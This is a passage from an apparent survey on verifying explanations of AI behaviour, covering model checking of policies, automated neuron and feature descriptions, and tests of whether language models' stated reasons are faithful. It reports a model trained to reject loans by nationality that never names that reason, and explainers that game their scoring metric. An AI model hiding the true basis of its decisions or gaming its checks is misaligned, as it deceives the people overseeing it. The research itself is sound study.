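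Gross (2026) gives a small example in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*. At the start, treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. A patient in the intermediate state survives with probability 0.8. The value of A is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, and the value of B is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A is the better action, so V at the start is 0.86.

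Gross and Spieker use such values to grade ten types of question:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is success from this state? | V(s) |
| Which action is best, or worst? (two types) | An action with the highest, or lowest, Q |
| How do all the actions rank? | The order of their Q values, with ties either way round |
| Which of two states is more promising? | The one with the higher V |
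| Which of two states is safer? | The one with the lower minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state |
| Does this group of states include a dead end? | Yes, if V(s) = 0 for any of them |
| Must every successful run pass through this state, one of this group, or which of these two? (three types) | A state qualifies if trapping the agent there makes the goal unreachable from the start |

Three language models were tested in seven environments: a slippery grid, two puzzles (crossing a river with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and measuring water with jugs), and simulations of delivery, share trading, job scheduling and a dam. On average, Qwen3.5 scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70, and the small Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, below the 0.51 for random answers.

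Gross and Spieker describe these scores as shares of tests passed, with a stated probability counting as correct only if it equals V(s). But random answers to the probability question scored between 0.45 and 0.75, which is too high if only exact matches counted. The scores probably include partial credit for near misses, so Qwen3.5's 0.85 doesn't mean that it got 85% of the answers exactly right.

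Each model answered up to 20 questions of each type. The researchers chose these questions for difficulty, preferring, for example, pairs of states with nearly equal values and states with few optimal actions. For every combination of model, environment and question type, they compared the scores with those on randomly chosen questions. Models scored lower on the questions chosen for difficulty in 75 of the 220 comparisons, higher in 61 and the same in 84. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.035) but modest.

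Even that may overstate how much the selection helps, because the 220 comparisons include 55 for random answers. Scores for random answers fell in 27 cases and rose in 19, partly because a random guess is less likely to be right when fewer actions are optimal. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 31B are the two models that might be worth using as explainers. Together, their published scores fell in 31 cases and rose in 31, so the selection did not make the test any harder for them.

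### From the best policy to a particular one

All these questions concern the best possible behaviour in an environment. Gross and Spieker argue that an explainer must answer them correctly before it can faithfully explain any policy in that environment. This is reasonable for explanations that call an action safe or optimal, but many explanations make no such claim. For example, someone who doesn't know whether moving east was an engineer's best move can still correctly explain that the engineer did it to explore a new room.

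Knowing the best action also doesn't reveal what a particular policy does. In the treatment example, an explainer with a perfect score would correctly identify A as better, but a badly trained policy might choose B. GPT-4's mistakes about the Search agents suggest that this knowledge could even mislead an explainer into describing what a sensible agent would do instead of what the policy does.

Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has only one set of probabilities for what happens next:

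P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′),

where π(s) is the action the policy chooses in state s. If the policy chooses B at the start, the chance of survival in its chain is 0.32. The claim "it chooses B because B gives the best chance of survival" is then false, since A would give 0.86. Gross and Spieker point out that a model checker can answer questions about a fixed policy in the same way, but they did not test explainers on any.

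A tool called COOL-MC builds such chains. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank, and describes the method:

1. Start from the initial state and ask the policy for its action.
2. Label the state with that action and any other facts of interest, such as "weekend" or "out of stock".
3. Add every state that the action can lead to, with its probability, and repeat the process for each new state.
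4. Give the finished chain to Storm, together with a question about it.

The eight variables in the platelet problem have about 12 billion possible combinations, but the tool needs only the states the policy can reach.

For the warehouse robot, the useful labels are "near", for a person within two metres, and "stop", for the policy's action. The question is then

P = ? [ F (near and not stop) ],

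where F means "at some point". If the answer is 0, the robot's explanation is true in every state it can reach. If not, the explanation has exceptions, but the answer doesn't measure how common they are, because even a rare failure becomes likely over a long run. To compare the explanation with a tolerance, the checker should divide the expected number of violations in a working day by the expected number of encounters, separately for each direction.

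The chain can also help test claims about why a policy acts as it does. Gross trained a sepsis treatment policy on an MDP that other researchers had built from about 17,000 patient records, and the policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in that MDP. Gross removed the policy's inputs one at a time by setting their connections to zero, and measured how its behaviour changed. This and a related test indicated that the policy relied mostly on earlier doses, not on the patient's changing condition. An explanation such as "it raised the dose because the patient was getting worse" might therefore match the policy's actions but give the wrong cause. The test isn't conclusive, because removing an input can put the network in a situation unlike any it encountered in training.

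Model checking gives exact answers about the model, not about the robot. To build the model, someone has to divide distances and speeds into a finite number of steps and estimate how people move. If the model leaves out people who walk behind the robot, the checker will find no violations involving them.

### How many situations to try

Without a reliable model, a tester has to sample situations and run the policy. If the robot violates its explanation in a share v of the situations with a person nearby, n random situations will include at least one violation with probability

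1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

Suppose 10% of those people approach from the side or from behind, where the robot never stops. Then v = 0.10, and 20 random situations will expose the false explanation with probability 0.88. If only 1% approach from those directions, the probability falls to 0.18. To have a 95% chance of finding a violation, we need to test 29 situations in the first case and 299 in the second.

Sampling near the boundary of the claim can reduce these numbers. For "within two metres", the boundary is at two metres, where a small error in the policy's measurement of distance would matter most. Suppose a different robot stops for people in any direction, but fails in a fifth of cases when the person is between 1.9 and 2.0 metres away. If 5% of all nearby people are in that band, the violation rate is again 1%. Testing 20 situations from the band will reveal a failure with probability 0.99,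 compared with 0.18 for 20 random ones. To recover the overall rate of 1%, the tester then has to multiply the failure rate in the band by the band's share of situations, 0.20 × 0.05.

That wouldn't be enough for the original robot, whose failures depend on direction. "Whenever" covers every direction, speed and light level, so the tester should vary those as well. Testing five situations each from the front, back, left and right also makes 20, but is certain to reveal this robot's failure, even if people rarely approach from behind. A decision tree that imitates the policy can suggest what to vary. If it tests for "person ahead" just after "distance below 2.0", direction is worth trying. If the tree is wrong, the tester wastes a few runs but still judges the explanation by what the policy does.

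The results lead to a better explanation, that the robot stops when a person ahead is within two metres. But "ahead" is vague, so the tester needs to find its boundary too. If the robot stops for someone 30 degrees to the side but not for someone at 90 degrees, the tester can try 60 degrees and keep halving the gap. If the policy switches at a single angle, five trials will locate it to within two degrees, and the explanation can give that angle instead of "ahead".

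## Checking descriptions of neurons, features and circuits

A tester can check an explanation of a policy against the policy's actions, but a neuron or feature takes no actions. It produces a number, its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the language model processes, and later parts of the network compute with that number. A description can therefore be wrong about which texts activate the component or about how its activation affects the model's output.

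Most descriptions are based only on evidence about activation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) established the usual method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly, along with each token's activation (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). GPT-4 replied with a short phrase, such as "years, specifically four-digit years". Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used much the same method for sparse-autoencoder features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For each feature, they showed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, at a cost of about $200 per million features.

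A description of when a component activates leaves its effects open. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences.

### Predicting activity from a description

To score a description, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 again, as a simulator. It reads the description and a text, without the real activations, and predicts an activation for each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

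r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)² ),

where the sums run over tokens and p̄ and ā are averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its description is just "the word 'stop'". On the text "Please don't stop the music", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and the real activations are 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, so the correlation is 1. Adding "The bus stop was empty", where the simulator predicts 10 for "stop" but the feature stays at zero, lowers the correlation over all ten tokens to 0.67.

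The correlation would fall much further over ordinary English. When a description predicts every real activation and the word is rare, the correlation is roughly the square root of the share of predicted activations that actually occur. If one "stop" in 25 follows "don't" or "won't", the correlation is about √(1/25), or 0.2.

This does not show up in the published scores because of how the researchers chose the texts. A neuron is usually inactive, so a random sample contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of the most strongly activating texts and random ones. For the "stop" feature, every strongly activating text contains "don't stop" or "won't stop", and a random text seldom contains "stop", so the overbroad description would score close to 1 on such a mixture.

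Huang and colleagues calculate the chance of such a miss for a hypothetical neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The description is tested on five strongly activating texts and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the false half of the description goes untested. Bills and colleagues knew of the problem, and their list of contributions credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

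OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly even with this generous mixture, and that more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues reported that about 1,700 did.

### Sorting texts instead of predicting numbers

Paulo and colleagues replaced the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, a language model uses the description to pick out which of several whole texts should activate the feature. For the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", it should pick a sentence about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *fuzzing*, each text has some tokens marked, and the language model classifies whether they are the activating ones. A description that identifies the right tokens but not the context they need can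 score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

In EleutherAI's version of detection, each feature gets 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random texts that do not activate it. Fuzzing uses 70 activating texts, 50 with the correct tokens marked and 20 with the wrong tokens marked. With Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues put the cost per 100,000 features at $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. On 81 descriptions, the two cheaper tests matched human ratings at least about as well as simulation did, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for simulation.

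Testing descriptions on texts from the whole activation range reveals which ones are too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the most strongly activating texts were concise and specific but fitted weakly activating texts less well. A test on the strongest texts alone would have missed this, because the explainer had seen the same kind of text. Descriptions written from the whole range were sometimes too broad.

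Overbroad descriptions can still pass. Twenty random texts probably contain no "stop", so a scorer looking for "stop" sorts them all correctly. Fuzzing has the same problem, because the wrongly marked tokens are random words such as "the" or "music". EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples provide little information about precision, and has experimented with texts that activate similar features instead. Testing the "stop" description requires a near miss such as "bus stop", which fits the description but would never appear among the texts that activate the feature.

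### "All and only"

Huang and colleagues built a test around such cases. They took a description to mean that the neuron activates on every phrase that fits the description and on nothing else. To test the first part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 fitting words or phrases for each description and placed each one in a sentence. To test the second, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each token fitted the description.

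Precision here is the share of phrases fitting the description that activate the neuron, so low precision means the description overclaims. Recall is the share of activating phrases that fit the description, so low recall means it omits something. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6% of the whole set, and found an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. For example, the neuron described as responding to four-digit years activated on "1959" but not on "2003", and one described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

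Some of these errors reflect a strict standard. Any activation above zero counted, so a faint response to an unrelated word counted against a description as much as a strong one did. Recall also depends on how many sentences of each kind are in the test. Neither point justifies relying on the simulation score, though. Among the 300 descriptions, its correlation with a combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. All 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation, but the score still would not have helped someone choose among the best-scoring descriptions.

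Those results concern GPT-4's descriptions of a 2019 model's neurons. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tested newer descriptions of newer models, and split the claim about activation into three measures:

| Measure | Texts used | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Texts a language model writes from the description, and random natural texts | The written texts activate the component more |
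| Responsiveness | Natural texts from different activation levels, which a language model rates for the described concept | Texts with the concept activate the component more than texts without it |
| Purity | The same rated texts | The strongest activations all involve the concept |

Clarity and responsiveness are both calculated as |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept activates the component more than a randomly chosen text without it. If P is 0.9, the score is 0.8. If the concept makes no difference, P is 0.5 and the score is 0.

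One of their features responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural texts that activated the feature did contain the word. Clarity was low because a language model asked to write about belts writes about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature. This is the same problem as in the "stop" example, and writing new text from the description exposed it.

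Puri and colleagues used descriptions they had generated themselves to compare 1,000 neurons of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, with 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features from the same layer:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The features are each more specific to one concept, but a description has to be more precise to match it. A sparse autoencoder with four times as many features did worse on all three measures, probably because it divides concepts more finely and the finer distinctions are harder for the explainer to describe.

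They also examined descriptions of Llama 3.1 neurons written by an explainer that other researchers had trained to earn high simulation scores. Many of the descriptions had low purity. Keeping only the top tenth by simulation score raised clarity and responsiveness slightly but made purity worse. An explainer trained against one score may learn only to write what that score rewards.

### What a component causes

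To find out what a component does, a researcher has to change its activation while the model runs. Huang and colleagues replace the activation with the one the component has on another input. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". Suppose the researcher reruns that prompt but gives a "years" neuron the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year in this task, the answer should change to "2001".

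They applied the test to groups of neurons, using tasks such as converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. The relevant concepts covered about 80,000 of the published descriptions. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how confidently the descriptions linked them to it, and replaced the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks this changed the output no more than replacing the same number of random neurons. The descriptions did somewhat better than chance only for numbers. Replacing neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept in the test inputs changed the output much more on every task.

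They found no task on which replacing a *single* neuron changed the answer in the expected way. That is weak evidence against any one description, because hundreds of neurons may carry the same information and the rest can make up for the one replaced. The comparison between groups is a fairer test, and the descriptions mostly failed it too. OpenAI had stated that its method did not cover downstream effects. But a person who wants to change how a model handles dates will naturally start with the neurons labelled "years", and these results suggest that picking neurons at random would work about as well.

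Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, described features by their effects on the model's output rather than by the inputs that activate them. One of their methods multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final state into scores for possible next tokens, which gives a list of the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Another amplifies the feature while the model processes random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

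The text that activates a feature and the effect of the feature on the model's output can suggest quite different descriptions of it. In one example, sentences about business and competition activate the feature, while amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest a feature for trade wars, bidding wars and the like. EleutherAI found a more extreme case, a feature that activates on assorted function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but makes the model more likely to write "she", "her" and "herself".

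Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the two claims separately. To test the claim about activation, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. To test the claim about effects, they gave a judge the description and three sets of texts, one generated with the described feature amplified and two with random other features amplified. The judge had to identify which set came from the described feature.

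Descriptions from activating text did better on the activation test. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1, they passed 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for the two output-based methods. The output-based descriptions did better on the effects test. For one group of Gemma features, the judge picked the right set 55% to 57% of the time with those descriptions and 49% with descriptions from activating text. Guessing would give 33%. Descriptions that drew on all the evidence generally did best on both tests. The activation test is easy to pass, however, because the overbroad description would pass if just one of five sentences about "stop" happened to contain "don't stop".

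Paulo and colleagues measure effects with an *intervention score*. For a description z, they compare how probable a language model finds z after reading text written with the intervention and text written without it:

score = average of [ log p(z | text with intervention) − log p(z | text without) ].

A score of 1 (using natural logarithms) means that the intervention makes the description about 2.7 times as probable. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some features that look meaningless from their activating texts may therefore be simple to describe by their effect on the output, and an auditor who discards every feature with a low activation score would miss them.

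FADE's measure of effects, which Puri and colleagues call faithfulness, asks a narrower question than the word usually does. They multiply a component's activity by several factors, let the model write, and record how often the described concept appears. With R₀ as the share of texts containing the concept when the component is switched off, and R_max as the largest share at any setting,

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if R_max is below R₀.

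The average score was about 0.01 for neurons and 0.16 for features. If a concept appears in 2% of texts with the feature off, a score of 0.16 means the best setting raises this to about 18%. Taking the best of several settings favours lucky results, so the true effects may be smaller. A component that suppresses a concept scores zero, however well it does so.

All of these tests on amplified components share a weakness. A feature amplified far beyond its normal level may do things it never does in ordinary use. Paulo and colleagues warn that a strong enough intervention makes a model produce the same predictable output regardless of the feature. They compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by the shift in the model's next-token probabilities.

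Someone checking a policy can set a neuron only to values it takes in normal operation. Suppose a neuron in the warehouse robot's network has the description "person within two metres". To test when the neuron activates, she places people all around the robot and records the neuron's activation. If it does not activate for people behind the robot, the description is inaccurate, and she has also learned why the robot runs into them. To test the neuron's effects, she sets it in an empty aisle to the value it takes when a person is nearby, and sees whether the robot stops. Then, with a person ahead, she sets it to its empty-aisle value and sees whether the robot keeps driving. If the robot stops anyway, other neurons may carry the same information.

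### Circuits, and answers that models already know

A circuit is a set of components that carry out a task together. The best-known one completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers who studied it in GPT-2 small proposed roles for groups of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

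In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this kind of analysis. It uses Claude Opus 4.1 and studies one component at a time. In each round, it proposes several hypotheses, designs experiments (such as replacing the component's output with its output on another sentence), and revises the hypotheses based on the results. Claude then groups the components by function. They compared the agent with a one-shot system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and had to write a description straight away.

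Haklay and colleagues tried both systems on six tasks from earlier research, with circuits of 8 to 64 attention heads, and had GPT-5 match each description to one of the published ones. Both systems did fairly well. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component and did about as well as the one-shot system. Haklay and colleagues then examined whether the comparison was a good test and found problems with both the systems' descriptions and the published ones.

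The published answers are not always right. Earlier researchers labelled one component of the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this label. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. That is still far more often than chance, and the label came from a study of one kind of sentence, where it may fit better. But a grader using the published label as the key would give "often attends to the previous token" no more credit than the label itself, and could mark a more accurate description wrong.

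Claude had also memorised some of the answers. When asked about the Mary-and-John circuit without seeing any experiments, it listed four of the groups of heads with the same layer and head numbers as the published version. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. This was not obvious from the results, because Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, seldom used the published terms, and gave descriptions that did not match the published ones perfectly. On another task, Claude could guess the outline of the circuit from the prompts alone.

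To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy changed little until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, and then fell sharply for both systems, so Claude must have used the evidence to some extent. It is unclear why its accuracy held up until then. Claude may have fallen back on memory or picked out the real pattern despite the noise.

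One proposed test needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. The test exchanges each set separately between two heads, runs the model on 40 examples, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes.

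A standard clustering measure, the silhouette score, then grades the groups. For a head with average distance d_own to the rest of its group and d_other to the nearest other group,

silhouette = (d_other − d_own) / max(d_own, d_other).

A head at distance 0.2 from its own group and 0.4 from the next scores 0.5. A negative score means that it is closer to another group than to its own. The averages for the five tasks they report are:

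| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Recalling an object's colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking which box holds what | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups score higher than random ones in every case, so the test measures something real. But their scores are far from 1, and on the colour task they do no better than the one-shot system's groups. Runs whose groups scored higher also tended to agree more with the published groups, except on Pythia. Pythia is the model with the doubtful previous-token head, so errors in its published groups may partly explain the exception.

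Exchanging heads tests how the heads are grouped, but not whether the groups are described correctly. If both systems called the name movers "punctuation heads", the silhouette score would stay the same. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also look interchangeable, whatever they do. Two heads with the same function in different layers may fail the exchange because each has adapted to its own layer's inputs. The test is most useful for choosing among several runs of the same system, which varied a good deal. The descriptions still need a direct check, which for a claim about attention can be as simple as the count on 150 texts.

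### Where a bad description comes from

A low score can mean either that the explainer missed a pattern or that the feature has no pattern to describe. A better prompt might help the explainer find a missed pattern, but if there is none, only a better sparse autoencoder can fix the problem.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present an interface for telling these cases apart. For each of 16,384 features from the model Gemma-2-9b, it shows 20 activating texts, descriptions by three different language models, and each description's scores for detection, fuzzing and similarity of meaning. An expert works through three stages:

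1. Compare pairs of similar features and look for a concept split in an arbitrary place. One feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had a feature of its own. Each description looked right in isolation, and only the comparison exposed the gap.
2. Decide whether the descriptions of each remaining feature match its activating texts.
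3. If they do not, decide whether the explainers missed a pattern in spelling or word form, missed a pattern in context, or had only noise to work with.

Three experts each spent about two hours categorizing 85 to 106 features by hand. A classifier then extended each expert's judgments to the remaining features. In all three sessions, 45% to 51% of features were classed as well explained, and most of the failures were noise.

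To check the labels, one of the researchers categorised the 233 hand-labelled features again with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The labels were scored against these new categories using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights the five categories equally. Rules based only on the automatic scores reached 0.36. The experts' individual sessions reached 0.37 to 0.41, and the pooled sessions 0.62. Nearly all of the experts' advantage came from features they had looked at themselves, where their hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. The classifier's extensions of those labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

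The shares for the whole set are therefore rough, especially for the finer categories. The number of features attributed to missed spelling patterns was 70 in one expert's session and 1,187 in another's. The finding that noise is the main failure is more reliable, because it also holds among the features the experts labelled by hand.

The score-based rules recognised only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% as well explained, which is the most worrying result for anyone relying on automatic scores. When a feature activates on a jumble of texts, a vague description can apparently still distinguish them from random texts well enough to pass. Language models can also produce misleading labels that automated scoring accepts.

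### Turning internal activity into text

The descriptions so far are meant to hold for a component across all texts, while other tools describe the model's internal state, or activations, at a single moment. In early versions, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, a researcher writes a prompt asking for the meaning of a placeholder word, inserts the activations at that word's position, and lets the model continue. Later tools use models trained to interpret activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to put activations into words. Anthropic describes its Activation Oracles, from December 2025, as language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe activations in whole paragraphs.

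Detection and fuzzing don't apply here, because the text describes a single state, so there is no set of activating examples to sort. A natural language autoencoder has a built-in check, in which a second network tries to rebuild the original activations from the text. This can succeed even when the text's statements are false. For example, the name of a king whom the input never mentions may still help the second network by indicating the right dynasty.

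Three other checks follow from methods already described. The first is to create cases with a known answer, for example by giving a model a secret in its instructions and seeing whether the tool finds it in the activity on a later, unrelated sentence. The second is to scramble the evidence, as Haklay and colleagues did. If a tool gives the same answer when it receives activity from a different text, its answer is based on the question, not the activity. The third is to intervene on the model. A tester changes one statement in the paragraph, rebuilds the activations from the edited version, puts them back into the model and sees whether the output changes to match. Only this check tests whether the model uses the information.

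None of these checks settles whether a statement about the model's own reasoning is true on a real task, where nobody planted the answer, and this is the case that matters most to an overseer. Tests on known cases give an error rate, but it may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, the December 2026 post mentioned at the start, Lindsey writes that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic uses in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. They are safer as a source of leads. An investigator who follows up a false suspicion loses some time, but if a tool's description omits a real problem, nobody has a reason to look for it.

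## Checking a language model's account of its own decisions

A language model that makes a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, can also explain it, which makes the model both the policy and the explainer. Its explanation may be wrong even though it made the decision itself, because it learned to write explanations largely from human text, and training can reward a convincing explanation whether or not it matches the computation behind the decision. A model may write its explanation after deciding, or it may first write out its reasoning in a *chain of thought*, which can influence the decision as well as describe it.

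### Changing one detail of the input

The *counterfactual test* checks whether an explanation mentions a detail that changed the decision:

1. Record the model's decision on an input.
2. Change one detail and ask for a new decision and explanation.
3. If the decision stays the same, try another detail.
4. If the decision changes, look for the detail in the new explanation. If it is missing, the explanation fails.

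For example, a 65-year-old Canadian administrator with a bachelor's degree asks for a loan of $5,000. He earns $63,265 a year and spends $64,355. The model approves the loan and calls the deficit "not significant enough to be a major concern". When a tester changes "Canadian" to "American", the model rejects the application, writing that the deficit could indicate financial strain and that the applicant may soon retire. Nationality changed the decision, but the model doesn't give it as a reason, so the explanation fails. Both responses come from an experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), described below.

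*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test and applied it to small models trained to answer questions and explain their answers. It changed the inputs only by inserting words. One model had to compare a description of a musician in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

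For each input, they tried 16 random adjectives or adverbs and 16 insertions from a second model, which they had trained to find words that change the answer. The ranges below cover four versions of the explaining model:

| Task | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Of those, explanation omitted the insertion | Failures as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
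| Common-sense questions | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Which sentence violates common sense? | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last column counts an input if any of the 32 insertions exposed a failure, so it is not the share of explanations that are unfaithful. More insertions could expose more failures. On the other hand, an insertion may change the answer only by shifting the model's attention to a different word, and an explanation that names that word would then be partly right. Atanasova and colleagues expected such cases to be rare but did not measure them.

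### Rebuilding the input from the stated reasons

Atanasova and colleagues also ran a *reconstruction test*, which works in the opposite direction. They built a new input from the reasons in the explanation. If those reasons were enough to produce the decision, the model should make the same decision again.

In one case, a model read that people were standing outside a building and talking, and had to judge whether they were "having a chat before going into the work building". It answered "neutral", explaining that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The researchers tested this reason with a new pair of sentences, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". The model answered that the second followed from the first, which contradicts its explanation.

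On this task, many explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so a program could rebuild 39% to 45% of the inputs. According to the paper's results table, 17% to 24% of the rebuilt inputs led to a different answer. On the task of spotting the sentence that violates common sense, 23% to 40% of the rebuilt inputs did. The researchers found no way to rebuild inputs for the third task.

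In the loan example, the Canadian's application already serves as a reconstruction. Every reason the model gave for rejecting the American applied equally to the Canadian, whose loan it approved, so those reasons can't have been sufficient for a rejection.

Failures are harder to interpret when an explanation leaves out obvious background, because the rebuilt input lacks it too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a newer variant that needs no templates. A model answers the question from the explanation alone. A language model then makes the smallest edit to the explanation that would support a different answer, and the first model answers again from the edited version to see whether its answer changes. This tests whether the answer follows from the explanation alone, but the model could also see the input when it first decided, and may have relied on that instead.

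### A learned bias that the model never stated

Neither test requires knowing the model's real rule. *Do models say what they learn?* instead trained a model on a chosen rule, so the content of a true explanation was known in advance. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion parameters, and it assessed made-up loan applicants with an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model wrote its reasoning before each recommendation, and training neither rewarded nor penalized what the reasoning said.

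The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, usually in a recap of the application, compared with 42.8% before training.

The reasoning still contributed to the recommendation. The experimenters took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, although the learned rule would have reversed them. Nationality had apparently biased the reasoning, which in turn influenced the recommendation. In the paired example, the model describes the same $1,090 deficit as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American, for whom it also miscalculates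 the deficit as $1,190. It describes the same $5,000 loan as small relative to the Canadian's income but as a significant portion of the American's.

Readers of the study objected that the reasoning often ends with a phrase that effectively gives the verdict, such as "likely to repay the loan on time", which leaves little to decide. In a follow-up, 75% of the recommendations stayed the same when the model could add to the old reasoning before answering. When it received only the first half of the reasoning and wrote the rest itself, 37% stayed the same.

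A chat model may avoid citing nationality because it is an improper ground for refusing a loan. The experimenters therefore tried other rules, including some based on more acceptable grounds such as education. The model learned nearly all of them, and for most it still seldom named the deciding attribute. These results are more preliminary, because it is hard to define when reasoning "uses" an attribute. For example, one rule approved only people who spent more than they earned. The model often discussed net income, which seemed to state the rule, but it treated the same deficit differently from one applicant to the next. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* reports similar trouble with harmless rules, such as subtracting one number from another before looking up a colour.

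The experimenters suggest a simpler cause. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does, and this model never cited nationality to begin with, so there was nothing to strengthen. They also point out that anyone who compared approval rates by nationality would find the bias immediately, but someone would have to suspect nationality to make that comparison.

### Empty mentions, small influences and untried changes

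An explanation that repeats the whole input always passes the counterfactual test, because it mentions everything. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection, and the loan model's recaps show the problem in practice. A program that searched for the word "American" would pass a recap such as "The applicant is a 35-year-old American female", even though the model gives other reasons for its decision.

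Siegel and colleagues also object to counting only changed decisions. An edit that raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% counts as important, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not. They measure the size of the shift instead. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the edit,

shift = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over the possible answers x.

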